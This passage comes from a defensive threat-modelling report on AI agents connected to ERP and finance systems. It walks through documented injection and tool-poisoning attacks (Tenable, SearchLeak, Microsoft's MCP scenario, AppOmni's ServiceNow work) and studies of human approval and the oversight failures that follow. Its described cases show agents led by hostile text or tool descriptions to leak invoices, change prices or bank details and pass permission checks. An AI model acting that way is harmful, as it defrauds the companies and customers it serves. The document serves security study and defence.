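An attacker who can talk to an agent can give it malicious instructions openly. In December 2025 the security company Tenable described a travel agent it had built in Copilot Studio. Customers could chat with the agent about their bookings, and Tenable had instructed it to check each customer's identity first. The researchers asked what it could do, then asked for several bookings at once, and received other customers' payment card details. They then told it to change the price of a trip to $0, and it did, because its tool for editing bookings could change every field in the record.

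Tenable's booking agent was a laboratory demonstration with invented customers. It matters to ERP customers because the researchers changed a record, while the attacks on Agentforce and Copilot only extracted data. A manufacturer that lets customers change orders by chat could have the same problem. If the agent's tool can edit the price as well as the delivery date, a customer could set the price of a pump to zero. Three-way matching would not catch this because it covers only purchases, and the ERP system would invoice the customer at the price on the order.

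Employees can also attack by conversing with the model. An agent with its own highly privileged account may carry out a warehouse clerk's request that the ERP system would block if the clerk logged in directly. This weakens segregation of duties.

A link can put words into a conversation without the employee typing them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes SearchLeak, a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search that the security company Varonis found in 2026. Copilot passed the search term in a link's web address to the model as a prompt, so anyone who wrote a link could choose the prompt. Combined with two other weaknesses, this let an attacker take emails, security codes and files from the victim's account after a single click. The link led to a genuine Microsoft page, so an employee trained to check addresses had little reason to suspect it. Microsoft rated the flaw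 critical and fixed it.

Whether this applies to an ERP assistant depends on the product. If the assistant opens from a web address that can contain a question, the team should find out whether the question runs immediately or only after the user presses a button.

### A poisoned tool in four phases

Calder's map has no independent source for a supplier's account number. An obvious remedy is an outside service that checks whether an account belongs to the supplier who claims it. In June 2026, Microsoft used such a service in a scenario explaining tool poisoning.

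In the scenario, a finance team has a Copilot Studio agent that helps analysts with suppliers' invoices. The agent connects to an MCP server that holds the approved supplier records, to Outlook for correspondence, and to another company's MCP server, which checks bank details against a reference database. The manager responsible for the service approves the outside server, but no one carries out a separate security review.

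1. A developer of the outside server publishes an update. The tool keeps its name and the summary that users see, but its description now contains hidden instructions. They tell the agent to fetch the last 30 unpaid invoices, summarise them and attach the summary to its request, and they present this as a requirement of fraud detection.
2. The new description reaches the agent automatically, because MCP passes on such changes as they happen. Some configurations do not ask anyone to approve a changed description, so the instructions go live without review.
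3. An analyst asks a routine question about one supplier. The agent follows the description, collects the 30 invoices and sends their summary along with the bank details it was supposed to check.
4. The server returns a believable answer saying it has validated the details, and quietly forwards the invoices to the attacker. The analyst sees a normal reply, and with default settings there may be no alert.

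The attack passes every permission check. The analyst may read unpaid invoices, and the agent reads them with the analyst's permissions. The company approved the outside server, which checks bank details, so the agent may send requests to it. Together, these permitted steps send 30 invoices to an outsider, which someone asking about one supplier has no reason to do. Authorisation checks miss this because they evaluate each request separately.

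A new tool description can change an agent's behaviour as much as a new system prompt, but companies tend to guard the two very differently. Calder's staff write the agent's prompt and would notice if a stranger edited it, but the tool description sits on another company's server and can change overnight. Calder's map also needs an arrow from each tool server to the prompt, because the outside company controls the descriptions, and they enter the prompt before any supplier sends an invoice.

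Thirty invoices would be about an eighth of an average weekly payment run at Calder. Stealing their data would not itself take any money, but a fraudster who knows which supplier is waiting for which amount can write a very convincing request to change a bank account. In Microsoft's scenario, the hostile server returns a false validation only to hide the theft of data. If Calder relied on the service as its independent check on new accounts, the same answer could lead to fraud more directly by approving the attacker's own account.

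The scenario is an illustration, and how often criminals use the technique is unknown. Microsoft credits the security company Invariant Labs with disclosing it in April 2025, and says that attackers began using such techniques in 2026 against a growing range of companies' agents. Microsoft names no affected organisation, gives no count, and recommends its own products as the remedy in the same article. The mechanism is easy to verify, since anyone who runs an MCP server can change a description and see whether the agent follows it.

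### One agent instructing another

Some companies divide work among several agents, each with a few tools. This limits what any single agent can do, but the agents can pass requests to one another. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni showed how an attacker could exploit this request-passing in ServiceNow, whose software handles internal requests to IT, HR and other departments.

ServiceNow's default settings grouped agents into teams, in which they could find and call on each other. The researchers put instructions in a text field of a record. An agent with a harmless task, such as sorting records into categories, read the field and recruited a more capable agent, which could copy or change other records. The agents worked with the permissions of the employee who had started the task, so if that employee was an administrator, the text could cause changes that its writer had no permission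 to make. ServiceNow responded that the agents were working as designed, and it clarified its documentation.

ServiceNow could fairly call this a configuration issue, but few customers would expect a sorting agent to be able to do everything the agents around it can do. A team that lists only each agent's own tools will underestimate what an attacker can reach. It also has to list the agents each one can call, directly or through other agents.

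The same applies to ERP systems that accept tasks from outside agents, as SAP's Joule does through the Agent2Agent protocol. If an outside agent reads a hostile email before writing its request to Joule, the request comes from an authenticated partner but may contain the attacker's instructions. Splitting Calder's agent into one that reads invoices and one that edits supplier records would not remove this route if the first could still send free text to the second.

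### Flaws in the software beneath the model

An integration also depends on servers, software libraries and credentials, which have the same kinds of flaws as those in other software. An attacker may exploit these flaws without writing a prompt.

SAP AI Core, the service on which SAP customers train and run models, provides an early example. In July 2024 the cloud security company Wiz published a set of flaws it had found there, which SAP had already fixed. Wiz's researchers began as ordinary customers and ran a training job, a program that the customer writes and SAP's computers execute. From inside the job they got around the network restrictions and found internal services that accepted requests without a password. They eventually gained administrator rights over the cluster of machines, and with them access to other customers' files and cloud credentials. The weakness was in the separation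 between customers, which a customer cannot see or test. This is why a map should name the model host and identify who else uses it.

#### A library that could give away its credentials

A more recent flaw was in SAP's Cloud SDK for Python, a library that connects applications to services on SAP's cloud platform. The Hacker News' *SAP Discloses Critical CVSS 10 Flaw in Cloud SDK for Python* (2026) explains that it affected applications shared by several customers, or tenants. Such an application gives the library a short name to identify the tenant a request is for. The library puts that name in the web address from which it requests access, and sends the application's ID and secret there. If an attacker could choose the name and include characters that have a special meaning in web addresses, the library would send the secret to the attacker's server.

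With the ID and secret, an attacker could pose as the application and use any service it could use. SAP gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10, but it is dangerous only if an outsider can influence the tenant's name. A well-written application might prevent that by taking the name from a fixed list. Agents are often written in Python, so a company that has built its own on SAP's platform should check whether they use the library.

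SAP added a check in version 0.45.2 on 21 August, but version 0.53.0, released on 10 September, moved part of the library to new code that lacked it. SAP restored the check on 18 September, in version 0.55.1. The Hacker News ran SAP's own 11 tests on the releases, and the six published while the check was missing failed nine of them. SAP's advisory, published on 13 October, listed none of the six as affected. A company that kept its software up to date could therefore have lost the protection in September and, if it then stopped updating, concluded from the advisory that it was safe.

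#### The intrusion at SAP

In late November, attackers reached SAP itself. The German magazine Der Spiegel broke the story on 26 November, citing insiders and an internal memo. Its sources said attackers had stolen employees' authentication tokens and used them to copy and change source code that SAP keeps on GitHub, a service for storing and developing software. According to *Software giant SAP confirms cyber incident amid reports of source code breach* (Antoniuk, 2026), SAP confirmed only that it had found suspicious activity and taken protective measures, and said it had found no evidence of "unauthorized access to customer business data".

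SAP's reported countermeasures suggest that it took the danger of altered code seriously. According to the newspaper Handelsblatt, SAP restricted access to GitHub, halted automated steps in software development and replaced the digital keys it uses to sign its programs. Customers' computers check these signatures to confirm that an update comes from SAP. Zorz (2026), in *SAP stays tight-lipped on breach of its GitHub environment*, adds that SAP told developers to search their code for suspicious patterns. It was still unclear whether any altered code had reached a released product.

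By 4 December, SAP had not confirmed the theft of tokens or the changes to code (Rojas, 2026, *SAP confirms security incident after reports hackers stole employee tokens*). It also had not confirmed the suggestion by Der Spiegel's sources that the attackers used AI agents. Even if they did, AI would have been a tool of the intrusion, not its target. So far, there is no basis for telling SAP customers that their ERP systems or assistants contain hostile code.

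The intrusion still belongs in a threat model, because customers install a vendor's updates with little scrutiny. A changed line of code in an ERP component could weaken an authorisation check treated as reliable in Calder's map. Attackers have already used this route. Antoniuk recalls that the malicious code they put into SAP's open-source packages in April was meant to steal sensitive information from programmers and automated development systems. It is unknown whether that attack and the intrusion are connected.

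### The entry points at Calder

The table sets Calder's entry points beside the closest documented cases. Calder's details are invented.

| Entry point | At Calder | Closest cases | Status of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | The mailbox for invoices, open to anyone | Zenity's test, EchoLeak, ReLeak | Laboratory demonstration (Zenity); flaws in a live product, with patches listed for EchoLeak and two of the three ReLeak attacks |
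| Forms and stored records | Fields that suppliers fill in on the portal | ForcedLeak, PipeLeak, SalesBleed, ShareLeak | Flaws in live products, since patched or reconfigured |
| Conversation | Questions from employees, none from outsiders | Tenable's booking agent | Laboratory demonstration |
| Link | None, because the agent does not open from a web address | SearchLeak | Patched product flaw |
| Tool description or output | The bank-checking service that Calder is considering | Microsoft's invoice scenario | Illustration; Microsoft reports use by attackers but names no victim |
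| Another agent | None, unless Calder splits its agent in two | AppOmni's work on ServiceNow | Demonstration against default settings, which the vendor calls intended |
| Software and credentials | The agent's platform, its libraries and the ERP vendor's updates | Wiz's findings, the Cloud SDK flaw, the April packages, the intrusion at SAP | Patched flaws (Wiz, SDK); attacks in use (packages, SAP), the latter with its extent unconfirmed |

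Most of the attacks that went through a model ended with data leaving the company, and the researchers put much of their effort into finding ways to get it out. Calder's agent cannot send email, and an administrator could stop its screens from loading images. Together these limits would make it harder to take data out, but they would not prevent payment fraud, because a thief only needs the agent to change an account number.

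## Permissions, segregation of duties and human approval

An ERP system lets an agent change a supplier's bank account number if the agent's permissions allow it, whatever the reason for the request. This mattered less when only people made requests, because an employee usually knew why they were making the change and could explain it to an auditor, whereas a model may request the same change because of a sentence in an invoice.

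Agents can also use permissions that people leave idle. Employees often have access to screens they do not know how to find, because they kept the access from an earlier job or received it as part of a role. Microsoft documents a tool for its Dynamics 365 server that searches the menu for items the user's role covers, so an agent can find a forgotten screen as easily as one the employee opens every day. Excess permissions that did little harm for years become more dangerous when a company connects an agent.

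Some vendors want authorisation checks to include the purpose of a request. SAPinsider describes a NextLabs product that evaluates each request by its business purpose, the sensitivity of the data and the identity of the agent. Such a check could block requests that do not fit the task, but only if the stated purpose comes from a source that an attacker cannot write to. If the agent states its own purpose, malicious instructions in an invoice can make it state one that passes the check.

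### What a delegated identity prevents

SAP sets out how an agent borrows its user's permissions in Joule, under the name principal propagation:

1. The user opens Joule, which sends her to SAP's identity service to log in. That service may pass her on to her employer's own login system.
2. After the login, the identity service issues a token that tells Joule who she is.
3. Joule looks up her roles and works out which functions she may use in this session.
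4. When she asks for something, a connection service exchanges her token for one that the target application accepts.
5. Joule calls the application in her name. The application applies her permissions and returns only what she may see.

If a warehouse clerk at Calder asks such an assistant to change a supplier's bank account, the request fails at step 3 or step 5 because the clerk does not have permission to make that change. Delegation therefore stops a user, or hostile text that reaches the model during her session, from gaining permissions she does not have.

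It does not stop harmful use of the permissions she does have. If an accounts-payable clerk asks the assistant to process an invoice, and text in the invoice leads the model to request a change to the account number, the application receives a valid token from someone who may change account numbers. The assistant is then a confused deputy, a program that an outsider has tricked into misusing its legitimate authority.

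A company can reduce the damage by giving the agent its own permissions and allowing an action only if both the agent and the user are permitted to take it. In slides for a July webinar, SAP (2026) presents three successive checks based on this principle. The first determines whether the user may use the agent. The second, applied when the agent calls a tool, limits the agent to the permissions it shares with the user. The third is the application's ordinary authorisation check. If a clerk may change addresses and bank accounts but the agent may change only addresses, the agent cannot change a bank account for the clerk. This works well for permissions the agent doesn't need, but Calder bought its agent partly to handle bank account changes, so both the agent and the clerk would have that permission.

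### Whose account the agent uses

| Identity | Reach | Traceability | Ease of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated identity | At most the permissions of the user who starts the task | The log can name the user, and also the agent if the token identifies both | An attacker has to wait for a user with the right permissions to start a task |
| The agent's own account | The same permissions whoever or whatever starts the task | The log names the agent, but the requester only if the software records it | An email can set the agent off, and junior employees can benefit from its permissions |
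| Shared technical account | Everything that any of the programs using it needs | The log names an account that could belong to several programs | A flaw in one program, or one stolen password, opens the whole account |

Delegation, where the assistant acts with the user's permissions, suits an assistant that answers a person's requests. An agent that works overnight has no active user whose permissions it can use, so it needs its own account with a narrow role, or permissions that a user has granted it in advance. A shared technical account is easy to set up but has few other advantages.

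Integrations can also fall back on a technical account unintentionally. SAP's support article *Principal Propagation Not Working Between Service Cloud V2 and Cloud Integration (CPI)* describes a fault in which the user's identity was lost between two SAP products and calls arrived under a technical user. An architecture diagram would still have shown delegation. A simple test is to have two employees make the same harmless change through the agent, then compare the names in the ERP system's change log.

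### One invoice, two clerks

Segregation of duties protects a payment because a thief has to deceive or recruit two people instead of one. At Calder, clerk A may change supplier bank details and clerk B may approve payments, but neither may do both.

Calder considers replacing its agent's account with delegated identities, so that each clerk would have an assistant limited to that clerk's permissions. An email arriving at night could then no longer change a live record by itself. The threat modelling team tests the design on paper with a forged invoice for the €10,000 of motors. The invoice contains a new account number and a few lines of text addressed to the model.

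1. Clerk A asks her assistant to go through the day's supplier correspondence. It reads the invoice, reports that the supplier has moved to another bank and prepares the change.
2. Clerk A confirms it. The ERP system finds that she may change bank details and saves the new number.
3. Clerk B asks his assistant to check the payments due. It reads the same invoice and finds that the price and quantity match the order and the receipt. The account number also matches the supplier record.
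4. Clerk B approves the payment. The ERP system finds that he may approve payments, and that he did not change the bank details.
5. The payment run sends €10,000 to the thief.

Every role check passes, and an auditor would see two people who each did one job. The invoice and the supplier record agree in step 3 only because clerk A's assistant copied the number from one to the other, but the match looks like confirmation. The second assistant can mislead clerk B just by comparing the two documents accurately, without following any hidden instruction.

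A second approval can add much less protection when both clerks rely on the same evidence. The chance that a fraud succeeds is the chance that clerk A misses it, multiplied by the chance that clerk B misses it after clerk A has. Suppose, with invented figures, that clerk A misses one fraud in ten. If clerk B checks separate evidence and misses one in ten of those, one fraud in a hundred succeeds. If clerk B relies on the same invoice as clerk A and misses nine in ten of those, nine in a hundred succeed, barely fewer than the ten that would succeed with clerk A alone.

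The usual advice for agents does not address the risk that one person's text can influence several agents. *How AI agents securely access critical data in SAP environments*, published by the SAP consultancy IBsolution, recommends that the agent that searches a catalogue should not also place orders. This is sensible, since an agent that can only read cannot order anything. But both agents may read the same catalogue entry, and whoever wrote it can influence both the search and the order.

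### Finding the cases

The map of the integration contains most of what a team needs to find such cases:

1. List the pairs of duties that no one person may hold. The rules already in the ERP system are a start, but some companies enforce other pairs only by custom. Check the agents' accounts against the same list.
2. For each duty, write down everything that the person and the agent read before deciding, including summaries, replies from tools and fields in ERP records.
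3. Trace each item back to whoever controlled its content, and mark the pair if the same outsider appears behind both duties.
4. For each marked pair, suppose that everything the outsider supplied is false. Name the person who would notice and the evidence that person would use.

If nobody can answer the last question, one outsider can influence both duties, and segregating them protects very little. The team applies the procedure to three pairs of duties at Calder; the results given here are invented.

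| Conflicting duties | Outside content behind the first | Outside content behind the second | Who would notice a falsehood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a bank account; approve a payment | Invoice and the agent's summary of it | The same invoice, the summary and the changed supplier record | Nobody |
| Post a goods receipt; approve a payment | Supplier's delivery note | Supplier's invoice | The warehouse clerk, who counts the motors |
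| Create a supplier; place an order | Supplier's entries on the portal | Supplier's quotation | The production manager would notice an order for goods he hadn't requested, but not a fictitious company |

The goods receipt is safe only as long as a person counts the delivered goods. If Calder later lets an agent post receipts from scanned delivery notes, the supplier will control the evidence for both duties, even though no role or segregation rule has changed.

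### What the approver sees

Clerk A and clerk B are supposed to catch what the role checks miss, so it matters what their screens show them. The agent might tell clerk A in a summary that the supplier has changed banks and that the details are in order. The ERP system could instead show her that the old account has been on file since 2019, that the new number came from an email received this morning and that the next payment run is on Thursday. The agent read the thief's text before writing the summary, so the thief could have influenced it, but the thief can't change the date on the old record.

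In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters what the approver sees. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor only the totals. Hostile text in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the individual invoice lines into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor, and the tool, the recipient and the file name all look right.

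Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe. The researchers divided them into four groups with different displays:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
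| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Arranging those facts may have helped further, but after statistical adjustment the result was compatible with anything from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 more. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, the arranged display did no better than the log. The facts came from a recording of the agent's actual calls, not from the agent's description of them. Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, though half the requests they saw were unsafe and Calder's clerks would see forgeries far less often.

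People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion over their own judgement, which psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings by inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and those by very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The radiologists could at least check each suggestion against the image, whereas Clerk A has only an invoice that the attacker wrote.

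Users find it hard to recognise a compromised agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks in nine scenarios, without presenting them as a security test. In one scenario, participants chose a job candidate with the help of an assistant that a hidden note in a CV had manipulated. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, although 75.3% had felt confident of recognising AI risks. Technical experts did worse in some scenarios, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and made checking easy.

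Reviewers can also do many checks and still miss a defect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, however many defects they missed. An approver at Calder could likewise check the arithmetic, the order and the receipt carefully and still not telephone the supplier. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people missed errors when they saw only a list of summarised steps. Hossain and colleagues note that a better display in that research helped people find errors faster but also gave them false confidence.

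### How the number of requests affects attention

Clerk B approves about 230 payments a week. At the speeds Hossain and colleagues measured, this would take about an hour with the short description and a little over two hours with the display that shows consequences. Calder would pay for the extra hour every week, and clerk B might be less attentive by the end.

The largest experiment on whether human approval stops dangerous actions comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies replacing most approval prompts in the company's coding agent with an automated check. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same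 commands. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were working in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so the figures may exaggerate how careless a payments clerk would be. The decline still matters, because if clerk B approves the whole week's payments in one sitting, he will pass his fiftieth before he has finished a quarter of them. Anthropic also found that its users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. People may think harder about a few substantial decisions than about many small ones, though some of the rejected plans were probably unsatisfactory rather than dangerous.

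Older evidence from medicine suggests that repeating alerts is particularly harmful. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians in New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to act on a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference. This was an observational study of medical advice, but it gives Calder a reason to worry more about five warnings on one invoice than about a day with many invoices.

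People switch off approval prompts that become a nuisance. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which users had let the agent act without asking and 31 in which the prompt had told them too little to judge. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. It suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. For a change of bank details, that would mean giving the date of the next payment run.

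However, asking people for approval less often does not by itself make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who decided on each action separately let through 40.3% of the unrequested actions. Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but let through about 60% of the unrequested actions. They had set most of their rules to "ask", and they usually said yes when the agent asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's approval.

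### Two accounts of Joule

SAP customers will find two very different descriptions of which of these protections they have. SAP (2026) published a brief on Joule Agents in June, while Adversa AI's *SAP Joule Agent Security Risks* assesses all of Joule, including the chat assistant. Adversa AI, a security company, based its assessment on published documents, not its own tests. The assessment gives two different overall scores for the same product, 5.13 and 3.67, so its individual observations are more useful than its scores.

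| Point | SAP on Joule Agents | Adversa AI on Joule | Test that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | A subset of the user's, with a separate identity for each agent | The user's full permissions | Let a test user change addresses and bank accounts, but let the agent change only addresses. Ask for a new bank account through the chat assistant, then through the agent |
| Approval | The same approval workflows as for human users | Confirmation in the conversation, with no separate approval for each action | Request a bank change for a test supplier with the ERP approval workflow off, then on. See whether a second person has to approve it |
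| Logging | Permitted and blocked actions, and the user on whose behalf the agent acted | Conversation logs only if the customer opts in | Make one permitted and one forbidden request with conversation logs off. Ask an auditor who wasn't there to explain both |

On permissions, the two may be describing different parts of the product. Joule's ordinary functions act in the user's name, as in the five steps above, and the application applies all of the user's permissions. SAP's narrower limit is for agents, and SAP's documents leave it unclear when that limit took effect. SAP's June brief describes it in the present tense, but the July slides mark the intersection of the agent's and the user's permissions as containing roadmap items, and SAP's *Agent Identity* puts the release of the enforcement point between an agent and its tools in the second half of 2026. "Subset" is also a weak limit,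 because in the mathematical sense a subset can include all of the user's permissions.

The statements about approval can both be true. SAP relies on approval steps that already exist in the ERP system, so an agent's change to bank details goes to a second person if the customer has set up such a step. If not, the only approval may be the user's own "yes" in the conversation. SAP's training material *Agentic AI and New Security Challenges* lists human approval as required for high-risk or irreversible actions, but later says only that high-impact decisions "can require" it. SAP also promises that users can reverse what an agent has done, which helps with a supplier record but not with a payment that the bank has executed.

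The conflict over logging is mostly about terms. An action log records what the agent did, while a conversation log records what the user and Joule wrote to each other. Adversa AI is right that the conversation log is optional. SAP's *Requirement to change the configuration of opt-in/out in Joule for conversation logs* confirms that customers choose during setup whether to store it. With the action log alone, an auditor could tell that an agent changed an account number on clerk A's behalf, but not whether she had asked for the change. The conversation log might show that, but the sentence that misled the model was in the invoice, so Calder would also have to keep a copy of every document the agent reads.

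## Listing and ranking the threats

Calder's map shows where outside text and permissions travel, but not what could go wrong on each arrow. The next step is to list threats specific enough for a tester to try. A tester could try "an invoice leads the agent to save a new account number without a clerk's confirmation" in an afternoon, whereas "prompt injection" is too vague to test.

### STRIDE at one boundary

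Two Microsoft engineers devised STRIDE, the best-known set of questions for this purpose, in 1999. The name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat. Spoofing is pretending to be somebody else, and tampering is changing data without authority. Repudiation is denying an action when nobody can prove who took it. Information disclosure gives data to people who should not have it, denial of service stops a system from working, and elevation of privilege lets someone do more than their permissions allow.

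The team asks all six questions about each arrow on the map. The table gives an invented example for the ERP authorisation check, which receives the agent's request for a new account number.

| Category | Question | Threat at Calder |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Could anyone else send requests as the agent? | An outsider finds the agent's password in a script and logs in to the ERP system directly |
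| Tampering | Could anyone falsify the data in the request? | A hostile invoice supplies the account number |
| Repudiation | Could the person behind the request deny it? | The log names only the agent's account, so an employee who prompted the change can deny it |
| Information disclosure | Could the agent obtain data it doesn't need? | An administrator copied the agent's role from a finance employee's, and it includes a payroll report |
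| Denial of service | Could anyone keep genuine requests from getting through? | Thousands of fake invoices use up the agent's allowance of requests |
| Elevation of privilege | Could anyone exceed their own permissions? | An outsider with no login changes a live supplier record through the agent |

The payroll report is a new finding. Nobody had considered the accounts-payable agent a risk to payroll until the team read through the whole role to answer the disclosure question.

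The hostile invoice is in the table mainly because the team already knew about it. The request looks legitimate on this arrow alone because the attack began several arrows earlier, in the mailbox. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, similarly notes in *Agentic AI* (2025) that STRIDE and similar methods were built around conventional software flaws and need extending for AI.

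### Joining threats into attack paths

Analysts can extend STRIDE by connecting the threats it finds. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) does this for a healthcare assistant. It starts from a STRIDE analysis of every part of the system and arranges the threats in trees, each with an attacker's goal at its root. Some branches are alternatives, while others must all be completed, sometimes in a fixed order. Each path starts with preconditions that give the attacker a foothold, followed by the attack itself. The paper attaches each defence to the step it makes harder.

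At Calder, an attacker's goal might be to redirect a payment. Hostile text must first reach the prompt through an email, a field on the supplier portal or a tool's reply. The model must then request the change of account number, the ERP system must save it to the live record, and the payment run must take place before anyone notices. All three entry points lead to the same step. A better email filter would block only one of them, while removing the agent's permission to save changes directly would block the direct route from all three. The attacker would then have to get a draft past the clerk. Nagaraja and Bahsi found the same pattern in their hospital example, where very different attacks converged on a few paths with shared choke points.

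They also scored the paths using the exploitability part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual severity scale for software flaws. For steps that resemble no published flaw, they had to assume values. The scores are therefore useful for comparing paths consistently, but they are not measured probabilities. An earlier study they cite found that CVSS barely distinguishes between attacks on language models when analysts score each attack separately.

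### What the AI catalogues add

Several organisations publish catalogues of what goes wrong in AI systems. These catalogues work best as a second check. Once the team has written its own list, it can go through the entries and ask whether each could happen somewhere on the map.

OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications is the most widely used list of threats. Sotiropoulos sets out the 2025 edition in a presentation. It covers prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, supply chain weaknesses, poisoned data and models, careless handling of the model's output, excessive agency, leaked system prompts, weaknesses in document search, misinformation and uncontrolled use of computing resources. Excessive agency means that a model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires. The agent's ability to save bank details directly is an example.

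OWASP replaced its top 10 list for LLM applications in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026) lists excessive agency third, up from sixth, and uncontrolled consumption sixth. A threat model that refers to "number six on the OWASP list" therefore needs to name the edition.

OWASP (2025) published a separate list for agents in December, with contributions from more than 100 people. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises its ten entries. Several have no close counterpart in the older list, including corruption of an agent's memory, faults that spread from one agent to the next, and abuse of people's trust in an agent. The entry on trust would lead Calder's team to consider the summary that clerk A reads, which STRIDE does not single out.

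OWASP's longer guide describes 17 threats, with worked examples. In one, hostile text makes an office assistant replace a vendor's bank details with the attacker's, and the user transfers money to the attacker's account. In another, an agent that processes expense claims learns to accept fraudulent ones because the attacker keeps submitting slightly different versions until they look normal. Calder's agent has no memory between invoices, so the second example doesn't apply, but it would if a later version learned from past approvals.

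MITRE ATLAS describes attackers' techniques. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the CVE catalogue, developed it from a list written in 2020 with Microsoft and 11 other organisations. *The Risks That Bite*, a chapter of the online book *Building Agentic Enterprise*, reports that ATLAS gained 14 techniques specific to agents in October 2025. Once a threat has been listed, testers can use ATLAS to find ways of carrying it out, but it is less useful for deciding which business harms matter.

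The Cloud Security Alliance's method, MAESTRO, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the model through its data and software framework to the other agents around it. Teams look for threats within each layer and for chains that cross several. Agentic Threat Modeling's *Case Studies* describes such a chain in an expense agent. The model invents a rule, document search finds a passage that seems to support it, and the agent approves the claim. A team checking one layer at a time could judge each fault minor.

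The numbering of these catalogues can be confusing. In OWASP's guide, T16 is the abuse of protocols between agents, while in the MAESTRO case study it is a model that treats identical claims differently. Calder's register therefore uses plain descriptions.

Microsoft's guidance on threat modelling helps a team decide what belongs on the list by advising it to start from assets and from actions the system must never take. In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team published a taxonomy of agent failures that separates security failures from safety failures, such as harm to users. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories after a year of tests. Two of them matter particularly at Calder. An agent may disclose its own tools and rules to anyone who asks, and an attacker may place information early in a session that biases later steps, although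 no single step looks suspicious.

### Whether the frameworks cover invoice matching

Four business rules protect Calder's payments. Price and quantity must match the order and the receipt, the company must not pay an invoice twice, a clerk must confirm new bank details, and the finance manager must approve payments above €25,000. The table shows how close each framework comes to making a team examine such rules.

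| Framework | Closest it comes | What a team could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Tampering with data | An invoice that passes every rule and is still false |
| OWASP's 2025 list | Excessive agency, misinformation | The rules of any particular process |
| OWASP's agent list and guide | An expense agent that approves large sums without verification | Duplicates, split invoices, price tolerances |
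| MITRE ATLAS | Financial harm as a result of an attack | How the money leaves the company |
| MAESTRO's expense case | Skipped validation, wrong approval thresholds | Whether the correct threshold is a good one |
| Microsoft's guidance | A list of actions the system must never take | Any rule the team does not think of |
| Microsoft's failure taxonomy | Ways around human approval | An approval that takes place but checks the wrong thing |

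None of them specifically covers invoice matching. The MAESTRO case comes closest, but it tests whether the agent follows a rule, not whether the rule is sufficient. A supplier who wants to avoid the finance manager can send two invoices for €24,000 instead of one for €48,000, and the agent can process both as instructed. If Calder allowed the 8% price tolerance in Microsoft's matching example, a supplier could charge €270 for every €250 motor and collect an extra €800 on each order of 40. A clerk might notice the overcharging by the third order, but an agent that handles each invoice separately would not compare them.

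The team therefore needs to include someone from accounts payable. For each rule, that person explains how an invoice could satisfy it and still be wrong, and the technical staff work out whether the agent could bypass the rule.

### Four attackers to assume

Microsoft recommends asking what each adversary wants and how the system could help them. Calder's team assumes four adversaries and records what each one already knows or controls.

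A dishonest supplier has a genuine supplier record, real order numbers and a plausible reason to write to the invoice mailbox. This attacker may not need hidden instructions. *OWASP FinBot Lab* (Oakley and Modalavalasa, 2026), a workshop, gave the example of an agent that approves a $50,000 invoice because the invoice's description says "CFO pre-approved". A filter that looks for commands would probably miss those words because they are a false statement. A clerk could also believe them, but can ask someone whether they are true.

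An employee knows the approval limits and when the finance manager is on holiday, and can also question the agent. Microsoft's red team found that many of its most damaging attacks depended on first learning how the system worked, often just by asking it. At Calder, an employee who asked the agent about its tools might learn that it can save bank details without a draft.

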